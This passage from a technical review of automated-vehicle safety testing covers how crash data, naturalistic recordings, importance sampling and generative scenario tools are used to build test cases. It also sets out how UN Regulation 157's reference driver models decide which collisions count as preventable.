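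The main weakness is that the finished scenario may combine things that never happened together, such as the darkness of a fatal crash and the turning speed of uneventful daylight trips. If people turn more slowly in the dark, the speed in the test will be too high. Engineers can reduce this problem by using only recordings made in matching conditions, but that leaves them with less data. Ali and colleagues explain how to generate the files but do not report how an automated vehicle performed in the resulting tests, so it is hard to judge how realistic the tests are.

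Bäumler and Prokop try a similar combination in *Test Scenario Fusion* (2024), but with police accident data and video observations of traffic. They use 1,648 scenarios from German data. They note that no source provides every kind of information a test scenario needs, and that the available sources often cover different places and periods.

### NHTSA's scenario descriptions

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, developed an earlier method for NHTSA. NIST's *Development of Safety Testing for ADSs*, a presentation by the US standards institute, summarises its four parts. For the cut-in, they could be:

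- the manoeuvre, which is to continue in the same lane
- the elements of the operational design domain, such as a dry motorway in daylight
- the response to objects and events, which is to notice the other car and slow down
- the behaviour if something fails, for example if a radar unit stops working as the car moves across.

Crash records could not have supplied the last part, because human drivers do not have radar units that fail.

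Rao and colleagues used this framework as one of their sources. They chose four scenarios from human crash data: rear-end, lane change, crossing paths, and collisions with people or animals. They added merging onto a motorway because several published lists of driving skills for automated vehicles include it, although it is not a crash type in the US lists. For each scenario, they describe the starting conditions, the surroundings, the main other road user, the rest of the traffic and the state of the automated driving system.

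Their concrete examples come from existing NHTSA track procedures and cover a small part of the logical ranges. The cut-in procedure has six combinations of speed and braking. All the cars start at 15 or 25 mph, and the car that cuts in then brakes at 0.3 or 0.5 g. At 25 mph, the procedure also repeats both tests with light braking during the lane change. Trying only ten values for each of the six quantities in the earlier table would produce a million combinations, so engineers also need a way to choose among them.

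Rao, Salaani and colleagues (2023) describe six more scenarios in a second part. In one, the car ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped vehicle. Others involve roadworks, parking, emergency vehicles and school buses. For this part, they also reviewed California's reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, so their scenarios no longer depend only on crashes by human drivers.

### From sequences of events to single crashes

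Police records give more detail about the order of events than a crash type does. In *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2022) used this information to classify 39,850 CRSS crashes, which represent nearly six million nationally. They coded each crash as a sequence of what each vehicle was doing, what made the situation critical, how each driver tried to avoid the crash and what hit what.

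They then measured the difference between two sequences by counting the codes they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If two crashes are identical except that one driver braked and the other steered, the difference is one replacement. Grouping similar sequences within the database's existing crash categories produced 55 types. In the most common type, which accounts for 17.1% of the crashes, a vehicle going straight hits a stopped one.

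The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how features depend on one another, to find suitable conditions for each type. In one of the types most often linked to deaths, a car turns left out of a side road and a car on the main road hits it. According to the model, this happens most often at four-way junctions with a sign on the side road. About 82% of these crashes happen by day, and about 95% do not involve speeding. An engineer could use this information to build the junction, but would still not know the speeds or distances. Song and colleagues describe adding vehicle motion as an important next step towards concrete scenarios.

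They also suggest running every scenario twice, with the automated vehicle in each role. For example, when a car pulls out of a side road, an automated vehicle on the main road has to respond to it, but an automated vehicle on the side road can wait for a safe gap and avoid the conflict. That is a good result, but it shows little about how the vehicle handles an emergency.

Engineers can reconstruct one crash at a time, so that the speeds, distances and road layout all come from the same event. This preserves any unusual combination of values that made the crash dangerous. *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes* (Galloway, 2023) describes how Waymo researchers reconstructed crashes and replaced one of the human drivers with a simulated Waymo vehicle. However, each reconstruction produces only one concrete scenario. If the Waymo vehicle avoids that crash,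 engineers still have to vary the speeds and timing to find out how close it came to failing.

### Starting from disturbances

Engineers can also begin with the ways in which driving can go wrong, whether or not people often crash in those ways. In November 2022, ISO (2022) published ISO 34502, a standard for evaluating automated driving systems with scenarios on limited-access highways, such as motorways. It divides critical scenarios into three groups, each with its own annex. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) uses the same division in its guidance and calls the groups disturbances. For the cut-in, the three could be:

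| Disturbance | What it affects | Example in the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | What other road users do | The other car moves into the lane |
| Perception | What the sensors detect | Spray hides the car until it is already in the lane |
| Vehicle motion | How the vehicle responds to its controls | A wet surface makes braking less effective |

JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0* includes blind spots and communication problems under perception. Version 4.0 adds motorcycle scenarios and updates its road shapes with real map data.

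An engineer can combine all three disturbances in one test, even if no crash record contains that combination. This is an advantage when testing automated vehicles, because their sensors can fail in ways that human eyes do not. But a list of disturbances does not show how common each combination is, so engineers still need recordings of real traffic to decide which ones a vehicle is likely to meet.

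### On the track and in the simulator

On a test track, the vehicle uses its real sensors, brakes and tyres, so the test shows both whether it detected the other car and whether it braked hard enough. But track tests are slow to set up, and engineers have to limit the danger. NHTSA's cut-in tests start at no more than 25 mph, less than half the test car's speed in the worked example.

Track tests also vary between runs, even at the same settings. NHTSA allows the other car's braking to vary by 0.05 g either way, so a car set to brake at 0.3 g can brake at anything from 0.25 to 0.35 g. If the other car in the worked example braked within that range as it entered the lane, a test car that reacted in 0.5 seconds would need to brake at between 4.4 and 5.7 m/s². The same vehicle might therefore pass one run and fail the next.

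A simulator can repeat a run exactly, at any speed and without risk, but its results depend on how well it represents the sensors. Rao and colleagues leave sensing out of their scenario descriptions and assume that the planning software receives a correct list of nearby objects and their positions, partly because developers can test the sensors separately. This assumption is useful for finding bad decisions but hides the effect of bad measurements. Suppose the vehicle in the worked example reacts after 2 seconds, when the real gap is 7 m, but its sensors measure 9 m. It would brake at 2.7 m/s² instead of the necessary 3.5 m/s² and, unless it corrected the error in time, hit the other car at a relative speed of about 3.3 m/s. A simulator that supplied the true distance would record no crash.

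Galloway combined the two methods to study such errors. He used crash records to choose common junction scenarios for an urban taxi, such as a car turning left across oncoming traffic. He then staged them on a test road with a converted Lincoln carrying cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The cars passed each other without colliding, and he compared the positions the sensors measured with accurate satellite positions. He added the measured errors to simulated crashes in which the automated vehicle braked or steered away.

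The errors changed the estimated injury risk by an amount that depended on the crash type and the evasive manoeuvre, mainly because a small shift in position can change the angle of impact. These results apply to one prototype, but the method could work for other vehicles.

According to *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, engineers in the PEGASUS project run regular scenarios in simulation and critical ones on a test course. This saves track time, but if the simulator misrepresents the sensors, a dangerous scenario may be classified as regular and not tested on the track.

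### Where information is lost

Some crash types are excluded before anyone chooses test values. Rao and colleagues have no separate tests for losing control or leaving the road, because engineers would have to steer the vehicle into the skid themselves, which would test whether it follows commands rather than how well it drives. The omission matters because run-off-road crashes do so much harm. Engineers can still watch for these failures in other tests, for example by placing a stopped car on a wet bend, but Rao and colleagues warn that a vehicle that never skids in those tests may still be unsafe.

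Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include correlations between its parameters but do not require them. Without correlations, a list of ranges allows combinations that do not occur. In NHTSA's cut-in ranges, for example, the road's friction coefficient can be 0.1 while the other car brakes at 1.5 g. On a level road, ordinary tyres limit braking to roughly the friction coefficient times g, or 0.1 g on that surface.

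Other combinations are possible but misleading. Suppose that engineers record two cut-ins, one with a short gap and a low closing speed, and one with a long gap and a high closing speed. If they keep only the ranges, they can also generate the last two rows of this table:

| Gap | Closing speed | Recorded? | Braking needed after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 m/s | Yes | 0.2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 15 m/s | Yes | 3.5 m/s² |
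| 10 m | 15 m/s | No | 45 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2 m/s | No | 0.05 m/s² |

No road car can brake at 45 m/s², and 0.05 m/s² is hardly braking, so a test using either value would not help to tell a good system from a bad one. Real drivers sometimes cut in dangerously, so engineers should keep some extreme combinations of values, but they need recordings of real driving to decide which ones are plausible.

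On the road, a driver who starts to cut in may see the car behind and speed up or move back. In a scripted test, the other car follows its instructions whatever the test car does. NHTSA specifies an exact path for the lane change so that different laboratories can repeat it. This makes the results comparable but leaves out anything the other driver might have done to avoid the crash.

Scripts cause a different problem when the automated vehicle drives differently from the person in the recording. If the automated vehicle is slower, the car that cuts in may be far ahead by the time it changes lanes, and the test becomes too easy. Engineers can prevent this by triggering the lane change when the two cars are a set distance apart. But the trigger also removes any benefit from careful driving, because a vehicle that leaves extra room will still face the same short gap. If a simulated car behind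 the test vehicle replays its recorded path, it may hit the test vehicle when that vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did, although a real driver behind would have slowed down.

A police record may contain "rain" and "daylight", but not details that affect sensors, such as how much spray the tyres threw up or whether low sun was shining into a camera. Rao and colleagues' descriptions likewise include whether it is raining and whether the road has lane markings, but not how heavy the rain is or how faded the markings are.

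Naturalistic recordings preserve some of this detail. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, examines events in which something blocked the view or another road user behaved unpredictably. It suggests that automated systems may have trouble with blind bends, hills and hidden pedestrians, and that even a small set of recordings can reveal problems that contrived tests miss. Engineers could use the video to place a parked van or the brow of a hill in a test, but not to work out what a lidar would have detected, because the SHRP 2 cars had none.

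## Choosing and generating test cases in simulation

Even a simulator cannot run every combination of values. If each of the million versions of the cut-in lasts ten seconds, a computer that simulates in real time needs about four months to run them all. With ten quantities instead of six, and still ten values for each, there would be ten billion versions, which would take more than 3,000 years.

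Even a simple crash type has many versions. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used reconstructions of Chinese crashes to define a rear-end scenario on a dry, straight road in daylight. Only four quantities vary: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the car in front brakes. With 16, 21, 20 and 9 values, these combine into 60,480 tests.

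Which tests to run depends on what the engineer wants to know. Someone looking for faults wants the simulated vehicle to fail as often, and in as many different ways, as possible. Someone estimating a crash rate also needs to know how often each situation comes up on the road. The main methods differ in which of these they can do:

| Method | How it chooses tests | Finds failures | Estimates a crash rate |
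|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Every combination of evenly spaced values | Slowly | No |
| Adaptive search | Close to earlier tests that went badly | Quickly | No |
| Crash generator | Creates new conflicts, often modelled on recorded crashes | Quickly | No |
| Plain random sampling | As often as each situation occurs on the road | Very slowly | Yes |
| Importance sampling | Dangerous situations more often than on the road, with a correction afterwards | Quickly | Yes |
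| Representative segments | A small, weighted set of recorded driving | Some | In principle |

### Grids and adaptive search

A grid is the same for every vehicle, so it allows fair comparisons. *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* argues that independent test organisations need a fixed library of tests for this reason, whereas a developer can search for the limits of one system.

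The drawback of a grid is that most of its tests are easy. Zhou ran 11,000 tests chosen at random from the 60,480, with Baidu's Apollo driving software controlling the car behind. In 81% of them, the time to collision stayed above two seconds. Only 4.4% ended in a crash.

An adaptive search uses the result of each test to choose the next. Zhou's works like this:

1. Run a test and record the shortest time to collision.
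2. Change one of the four values, by a small amount if the test ended in a crash and by more if it was safe.
3. Run an untested combination close to the new values.
4. Continue from the new test if it was more dangerous than the last. Sometimes continue from it even if it was safer, so that the search does not get stuck among similar crashes.

With this method, 23.0% of the tests ended in a crash, about five times the share in random testing. With two other search algorithms, between 13% and 14% did.

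Zhou's coverage figures need more care. The abstract reports 84% coverage of safety-critical scenarios, but 84% is the share of the search's tests that turned out to be safety-critical. For crashes alone, Zhou gives a coverage of 96.8%, counting only crashes that at least one of the four methods found. The random tests provide a rough check on this. If 4.4% of all 60,480 combinations lead to a crash, there are about 2,640 to find. The random tests found about 480, which Zhou counts as 25% of the known crashes, so the four methods together found only about 1,920. On these figures, the search found about 70% of all the crashes. (The published numbers do not fit together exactly, since 23.0% of 11,000 tests would be about 2,530 crashes.)

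A search that favours dangerous cases will also find crashes that no vehicle could avoid. In the hardest case within Zhou's ranges, the test car is travelling at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car travelling at 5.5 m/s and braking at 1.85 m/s². If the test car reacts after half a second, it has to brake at about 11 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is more than ordinary tyres allow even on a dry road.

The 23.0% depends on the search algorithm and the 4.4% treats every combination as equally likely, so neither is a crash rate. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, nevertheless propose measuring safety by the share of all possible scenarios that are risky. They leave out how often each scenario occurs because complete data on driver behaviour are hard to collect. Their analysis suggests that this method ranks very safe vehicles in nearly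 the same order as crash rates would. It could therefore help to compare two vehicles, but not to predict crashes per mile. The share also depends on where the ranges end, because extending a range to include more easy cases makes every vehicle look safer.

### How importance sampling works

The most direct way to estimate a crash rate is to sample situations in proportion to how often they occur on the road and count the crashes. If the probability of a crash is p, the relative error after n tests is about 1/√(np). A 10% error requires np to be 100, or about 100 crashes. If one cut-in in a million leads to a crash, that takes 100 million tests.

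Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then giving each crash less weight. The estimate is:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th test, and C is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The tested situation has probability p on the road and q in the test programme. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

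Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, with a short gap and a high closing speed. The automated vehicle crashes in 1% of these and never in the others, so its true crash probability is one in a million. An engineer runs 20,000 tests and makes half of them dangerous:

| | Dangerous cut-ins | Ordinary cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road (p) | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share in the tests (q) | 50% | 50% |
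| Weight of each crash (p/q) | 0.0002 | About 2 |
| Expected crashes in 20,000 tests | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, but the engineer needed 5,000 times fewer tests.

The estimate is accurate only if p is. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as p implies on the streets where the vehicle will drive, the true crash probability is three in a million and the estimate is a third of the true value. Running more tests would narrow the error bars but wouldn't correct the estimate. Once someone has measured the real frequency, the engineer can correct it by changing the weight from 0.0002 to 0.0006, without repeating any tests.

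Importance sampling also relies on knowing which situations are dangerous, so it is much better at measuring known dangers than at discovering unexpected ones. Suppose the vehicle has a rare fault that makes it crash in one ordinary cut-in in a million, which doubles its true crash probability. The fault has only about a 1% chance of showing up in the 10,000 ordinary tests. If it doesn't, the estimate will be half the true value and look just as precise. If it does, that one crash will have a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to about 50 times the true value.

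### From one lead car to motorway traffic

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, applied importance sampling to a simulated automated vehicle following a human driver. They modelled the human driver on 1.3 million miles of naturalistic driving from a University of Michigan programme, then changed the statistics to make the interactions between the two vehicles more intense. This shortened the evaluation by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

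*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) extended the method to drivers who change lanes in front of the automated vehicle, and replaced hand-tuning with an automatic search for the best way to skew the statistics. The dangerous lane changes the search finds can also be used as track tests, so one set of simulations can both estimate a crash rate and find failures.

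Both studies involved only a few seconds of driving and one or two other vehicles. On longer drives, a few drives with very large weights would determine the whole estimate, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all its manoeuvres. A drive with 100 manoeuvres has a weight of about 13,800 if each manoeuvre is 10% more likely on the road than in the simulation, and about 0.00003 if each is 10% less likely.

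Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by changing as little of the traffic as possible. Their simulated motorway repeats these steps every second:

1. For each nearby vehicle, take all 33 possible manoeuvres (a lane change to either side and 31 rates of acceleration or braking). Multiply how often human drivers make that manoeuvre in the same situation by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the test vehicle.
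2. Select the vehicle with the highest score. If every score is zero, change nothing.
3. Choose the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from a mixture of normal driving and the high-scoring manoeuvres.
4. Let all the other vehicles drive normally.

Because the software under test is usually a black box, the simulator predicts its reactions with simple driver models. If these predictions are poor, the method needs more tests, but mixing in normal driving in step 3 limits how many more.

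Feng and colleagues tried the method on two simulated automated vehicles, one built from standard driver models and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 m, and the researchers ran tests until the estimate was accurate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

| | Standard driver models | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tests needed in normal traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
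| Tests needed in adjusted traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |
| Estimated miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |

The simulation changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres around the test vehicle, but the vehicle trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 4.6% of the tests, nearly 300,000 times as often as in normal traffic. The number of tests needed fell by a much smaller factor because the crashes had very different weights, so it took more than 1,000 of them to reach the accuracy that about 23 crashes gave in normal traffic.

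After weighting, the rates of all five crash types matched those in the slower simulation of normal traffic, but this does not show that either simulation matches a real motorway. Feng and colleagues took their driver behaviour from dry roads in daylight. The hardest braking in the simulation is 4 m/s², or about 0.4 g, well below the 0.65 g that SHRP 2 used to search for possible crashes. The simulation therefore contains no emergency stops by other drivers, and the figure of 1.54 million miles per crash excludes the crashes these would cause.

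In 2023, Feng and others at Michigan introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains the background vehicles mainly on the few safety-critical moments and drops the uneventful driving. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the same technique to adaptive test environments.

### Choosing 118 segments to represent all driving

Engineers can select a small number of real recordings and weight them so that together they resemble all driving, instead of modelling traffic. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with SHRP 2 data in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They started with 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 of the more serious crashes, excluding single-vehicle crashes. They described each segment with 48 measurements of the car's motion and its position relative to the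 nearest vehicle.

The algorithm selected 118 segments, spread out to include rare situations. It then gave common situations more weight so that the weighted set matched the full collection. Seventy-seven of the 118 are among the most unusual 1% of segments.

To estimate a crash rate, Qian and colleagues add up the weights of the failed tests, divide by the weighted distance, and correct for including far more crashes than occur in ordinary driving. They checked this method by treating the SHRP 2 drivers as the system under test. The estimate should have equaled the human crash rate, but it was 1.18 times that rate, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 3.14. This is reasonably close, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a vehicle that crashes half as often as people do from one that crashes three times as often.

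Another of their examples suggests that the formula can greatly underestimate crash rates. They suppose that a vehicle fails five common, quiet segments, and calculate that its crash rate is about 14 times the human rate. Three of these segments have weights above 0.02. If the weights represent shares of ordinary driving, the vehicle would crash in at least 6% of 15-second stretches, or about once every four minutes. The SHRP 2 drivers had about one such crash every 370,000 miles. The estimate is probably far too low because the formula applies the correction for extra crashes to every failure, including failures in ordinary driving. The 118 segments may still be a well-chosen set of tests, but the crash rates calculated from them are not yet reliable.

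### Generating new crashes from recorded ones

Recorded crashes are too few to test a vehicle thoroughly, so several research groups use generative AI to make more. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, combine naturalistic recordings with police statistics in a system called CrashSim. It creates a crash in five steps:

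1. Take a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recordings of ordinary city driving.
2. Ask an AI model that can interpret images to pick a nearby vehicle that could plausibly cause a conflict. The model also receives NHTSA's figures on how common each crash type is.
3. Find a similar event in a library of crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from SHRP 2.
4. Transfer the motion from that event, including when the driver began to react, to the chosen vehicle.
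5. Use a diffusion model, a kind of generative AI, to produce paths for all the surrounding vehicles. Peng and colleagues trained it on ordinary traffic so that the results would look natural.

CrashSim's library of recorded crashes makes its generated crashes more realistic. In two earlier generators, the vehicle causing the conflict mostly kept accelerating until it hit the test vehicle, whereas drivers in real crashes usually brake. Emergency reactions take up 32% of the time in the real crash sequences, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when CrashSim runs without the library.

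The mix of crash types that CrashSim generates is also fairly close to the real one. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match it, compared with 28% when Peng and colleagues removed the image-reading model. Some of this agreement is due to CrashSim receiving the real shares as guidance. It still produces too many lane-change crashes because nuScenes has many scenes with cars side by side.

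Olleja found that artificial crashes were milder than real ones. It is unclear whether CrashSim avoids this problem, because its measures of realism include braking, reaction times and the point of impact, but not impact speed.

Peng and colleagues generated more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes and used them to test five planners, the part of the driving software that decides where the vehicle goes. On a normalised scale, the planners' scores differed by only 0.08 on the original nuScenes recordings but by 0.58 on the generated scenarios, so the generated scenarios are much better at separating good planners from bad ones. However, Peng and colleagues generated them around the original car's path and kept them the same for every planner, so a planner that drives more slowly than the original car might never meet the conflict.

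Other generators are also designed to work with scarce data. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that learns what risky situations look like from a limited set of human crashes. Its simulated drivers behave normally until a risk appears, then switch to crash-like behaviour. In *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on 520 abrupt lane changes filmed on German motorways and report that it produces collisions more efficiently than a grid or manual design. Those lane changes come from everyday traffic rather than crash records, so they may not show how people crash.

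*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and found no standard way to measure the quality of the generated scenarios, so it is hard to tell which generator is best.

### How many crash types a generator can produce

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, counted how many of the 37 pre-crash scenarios in NHTSA's 2007 typology their system could produce:

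| Pre-crash scenarios | Number | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Involve another road user and suit the method | 23 | 71.3% |
| Can be expressed with public driving data | 16 | 57.8% |
| Produced at least one valid test | 11 | 46.9% |

The 14 scenarios that do not suit the method include crashes with animals and crashes involving only one vehicle, so run-off-road crashes are largely missing despite the harm they do. Seven more are left out because the public data lack necessary elements, such as the state of the traffic lights or vehicles that reverse. A scenario counts as covered if the system produces a single valid test of it, so the 46.9% figure does not show how thoroughly the system can test any scenario.

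In Zeng and colleagues' system, a large language model turns a written description of a conflict into formal rules, each of which can change the path of only one vehicle. The system first works out how the attacking vehicle would threaten a test vehicle that does not react. It then keeps the attacker's path fixed and looks for a response by the test vehicle that avoids the crash. These steps are separate because a program that adjusts both vehicles together can keep the test vehicle safe by moving the attacker away. When the rules could change both vehicles' paths, the share of valid tests fell from 71% to 1%.

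A valid test must contain a real threat that the test vehicle can escape. This rule excludes the unavoidable crashes that a search for crashes tends to find, but many of the tests were very easy. In the nuScenes scenes where a car ahead braked, half of the valid tests required braking of no more than 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues therefore added a setting that makes the car ahead brake harder.

On the same 64 scenes, the harder setting raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 13% to 42% and Diffusion Planner's from 8% to 11%. The harder tests reveal a weakness in Flow Planner that the easier ones largely miss, but neither of its failure rates measures how often it would crash on the road. Naturalistic recordings could show how often gentle braking occurs, because it is common, but they contain far fewer examples of the hard braking that made Flow Planner fail.

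## Setting the pass mark in company tests and regulation

Some tests, such as the hardest of Zhou's rear-end cases, end in a crash that no vehicle could avoid, so every vehicle would fail them if the pass mark were zero collisions. If engineers removed the difficult tests, a poor vehicle might pass as easily as a good one. Engineers therefore need a way to decide which collisions a vehicle should have avoided.

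*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two options for a pass mark from ISO 34502, the scenario standard for motorways. The first sets a maximum rate, such as one hazardous action in a given number of hours. The second requires the vehicle to avoid any crash that a model of a competent and careful driver would avoid. A rate is closer to what the public wants to know, but nobody can check it without exposure data. With a driver model, testers can decide whether the vehicle passes a single test.

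### How a driver model decides what was avoidable

A reference driver model is a mathematical model of a competent human driver. Engineers put it through the same simulated test as the automated vehicle. If the model avoids the crash, they treat the crash as avoidable, and the vehicle fails if it crashes. The vehicle does not fail for a crash that the model does not avoid either.

Whether the vehicle passes depends mainly on how soon and how hard the model brakes. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph when a stopped car comes into view 25 metres ahead. A model that brakes at 7 m/s² after one second needs about 26 metres to stop, so it crashes, and the vehicle can crash too without failing. If the model brakes equally hard after 0.75 seconds, it stops in about 23 metres, and the vehicle fails if it crashes.

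### The three scenarios in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) applies this idea to automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver need not drive but must take over when the system signals. According to United Nations (2020) treaty records, the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, provided that a system travelling above 60 km/h can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

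Under the regulation, a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex describes three critical scenarios: the cut-in; the cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and can reveal a slower or stopped vehicle; and the deceleration, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

For cut-ins, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. Engineers measure the time to collision when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula is the braking formula from the earlier cut-in example, rearranged for a vehicle that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At that example's closing speed of 7 m/s, the limit is 0.93 seconds, or a gap of about 6.5 metres. The gap in the example was 21 metres,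 so a vehicle that crashed would fail the requirement.

The rule's reaction time of 0.35 seconds applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The system therefore has about 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and the start of braking, which is less demanding than 0.35 seconds looks on its own. The other vehicle must also keep a steady speed, so the rule does not cover a vehicle that cuts in and then brakes.

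The rule for deceleration is simpler. The system must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless the other vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates.

### Two versions of a careful driver

The annex also contains two driver models, which manufacturers and approval authorities can use to decide which versions of the three scenarios are preventable. Both models can only brake, not steer. The table shows how they handle a cut-in:

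| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The two cars' predicted paths conflict |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes only if | Time to collision is under 2 s | The gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
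| Time to reach it | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

Model 1 always takes at least 1.15 seconds to start braking, however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the other car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of its lane, and the closing speed is again 7 m/s. The model then performs like this:

| Other car's sideways speed | Model 1 starts braking | Shortest gap at the lane marking without a crash |
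|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s after the other car reaches the marking | 6.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.7 s after | 9.9 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.9 s after | 11.6 m |

A quick lane change leaves any driver less time to respond, so the pass mark should be somewhat easier. But a human driver would probably respond sooner to a car that swerves than to one that drifts, and model 1 does not include this difference.

Model 2 calculates whether the other car could move into its path before it has passed that car. If so, it compares the gap with the distance it would need if the other car braked hard. It brakes gently when the gap is slightly too short and harder as the danger grows.

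This can make the model overcautious. Suppose the same two cars, each 4.5 metres long, are travelling at 25 and 18 m/s, with a gap of 21 metres between them lengthwise and 1.7 metres sideways. If the car ahead drifts sideways at only 0.4 m/s, it could reach the other's path in about 4.3 seconds. The model allows about 4.4 seconds for passing, so it detects a risk. At these speeds it treats any lengthwise gap under about 50 metres as unsafe, so it brakes at 4 m/s², although the car ahead may only be drifting within its own lane.

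Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation lists these parameter values without giving their source. They refer readers to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) for some of the background to model 1. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, discusses using both models to separate preventable from unpreventable scenarios on motorways.

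Researchers also use other reference models. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares four, including both models from the annex and one that follows the regulation's cut-in formula. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still uses Model 2, with the regulation's parameter values.

### How the two models compare with human drivers

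Olleja and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Leeds, found only one earlier published test of both models, which used drone recordings of everyday motorway traffic. In that test, model 2 often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. Nobody had tried either model on crashes or near-crashes, where a pass mark matters most.

The researchers used 38 cut-in near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which the driver was not distracted and braked rather than steered. Because the radar was unreliable, they worked out the other car's path mainly by marking its position in the video. They then removed the human driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested applied the brakes. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

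| Result in 38 near-crashes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, but no crash occurred | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference when it braked | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

In all three of model 1's crashes, the other car was moving sideways fairly fast, as expected from the model's fixed delay. Model 2 braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one of them it braked for a car two lanes away.

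The comparison somewhat disadvantages model 1. All 38 human drivers avoided a crash because the researchers selected near-crashes, so the sample leaves out attentive drivers who reacted too late. The researchers also counted a human driver as reacting once the car was slowing at 0.2 m/s², which may require little more than lifting a foot off the accelerator. That could account for part of the half-second. But a model of a careful driver should not crash where ordinary volunteers managed to stop, and model 1 crashed in three of the 24 events in which braking made a difference.

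If regulators rely on model 1, they may excuse a vehicle for a crash that an attentive person would have avoided. Model 2 can be too strict. Because it brakes at the first slight drift, it may avoid a car that later swerves and that a careful human driver would have hit. A vehicle that hits the swerving car would then fail. The regulation allows authorities to use either model for guidance, so the verdict on a crash could depend on which one they choose. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as how fast the other car is moving sideways, and checking new models against both near-crashes and crashes.

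### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference model, NIEON, takes urgency into account. The name stands for a driver who is non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, Waymo developed the model because it believes conventional models make simulated people respond too late when danger develops quickly and too soon when it develops slowly.

In NIEON, the response time increases with the time the surprising event takes to unfold:

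response time = intercept + slope × unfolding time

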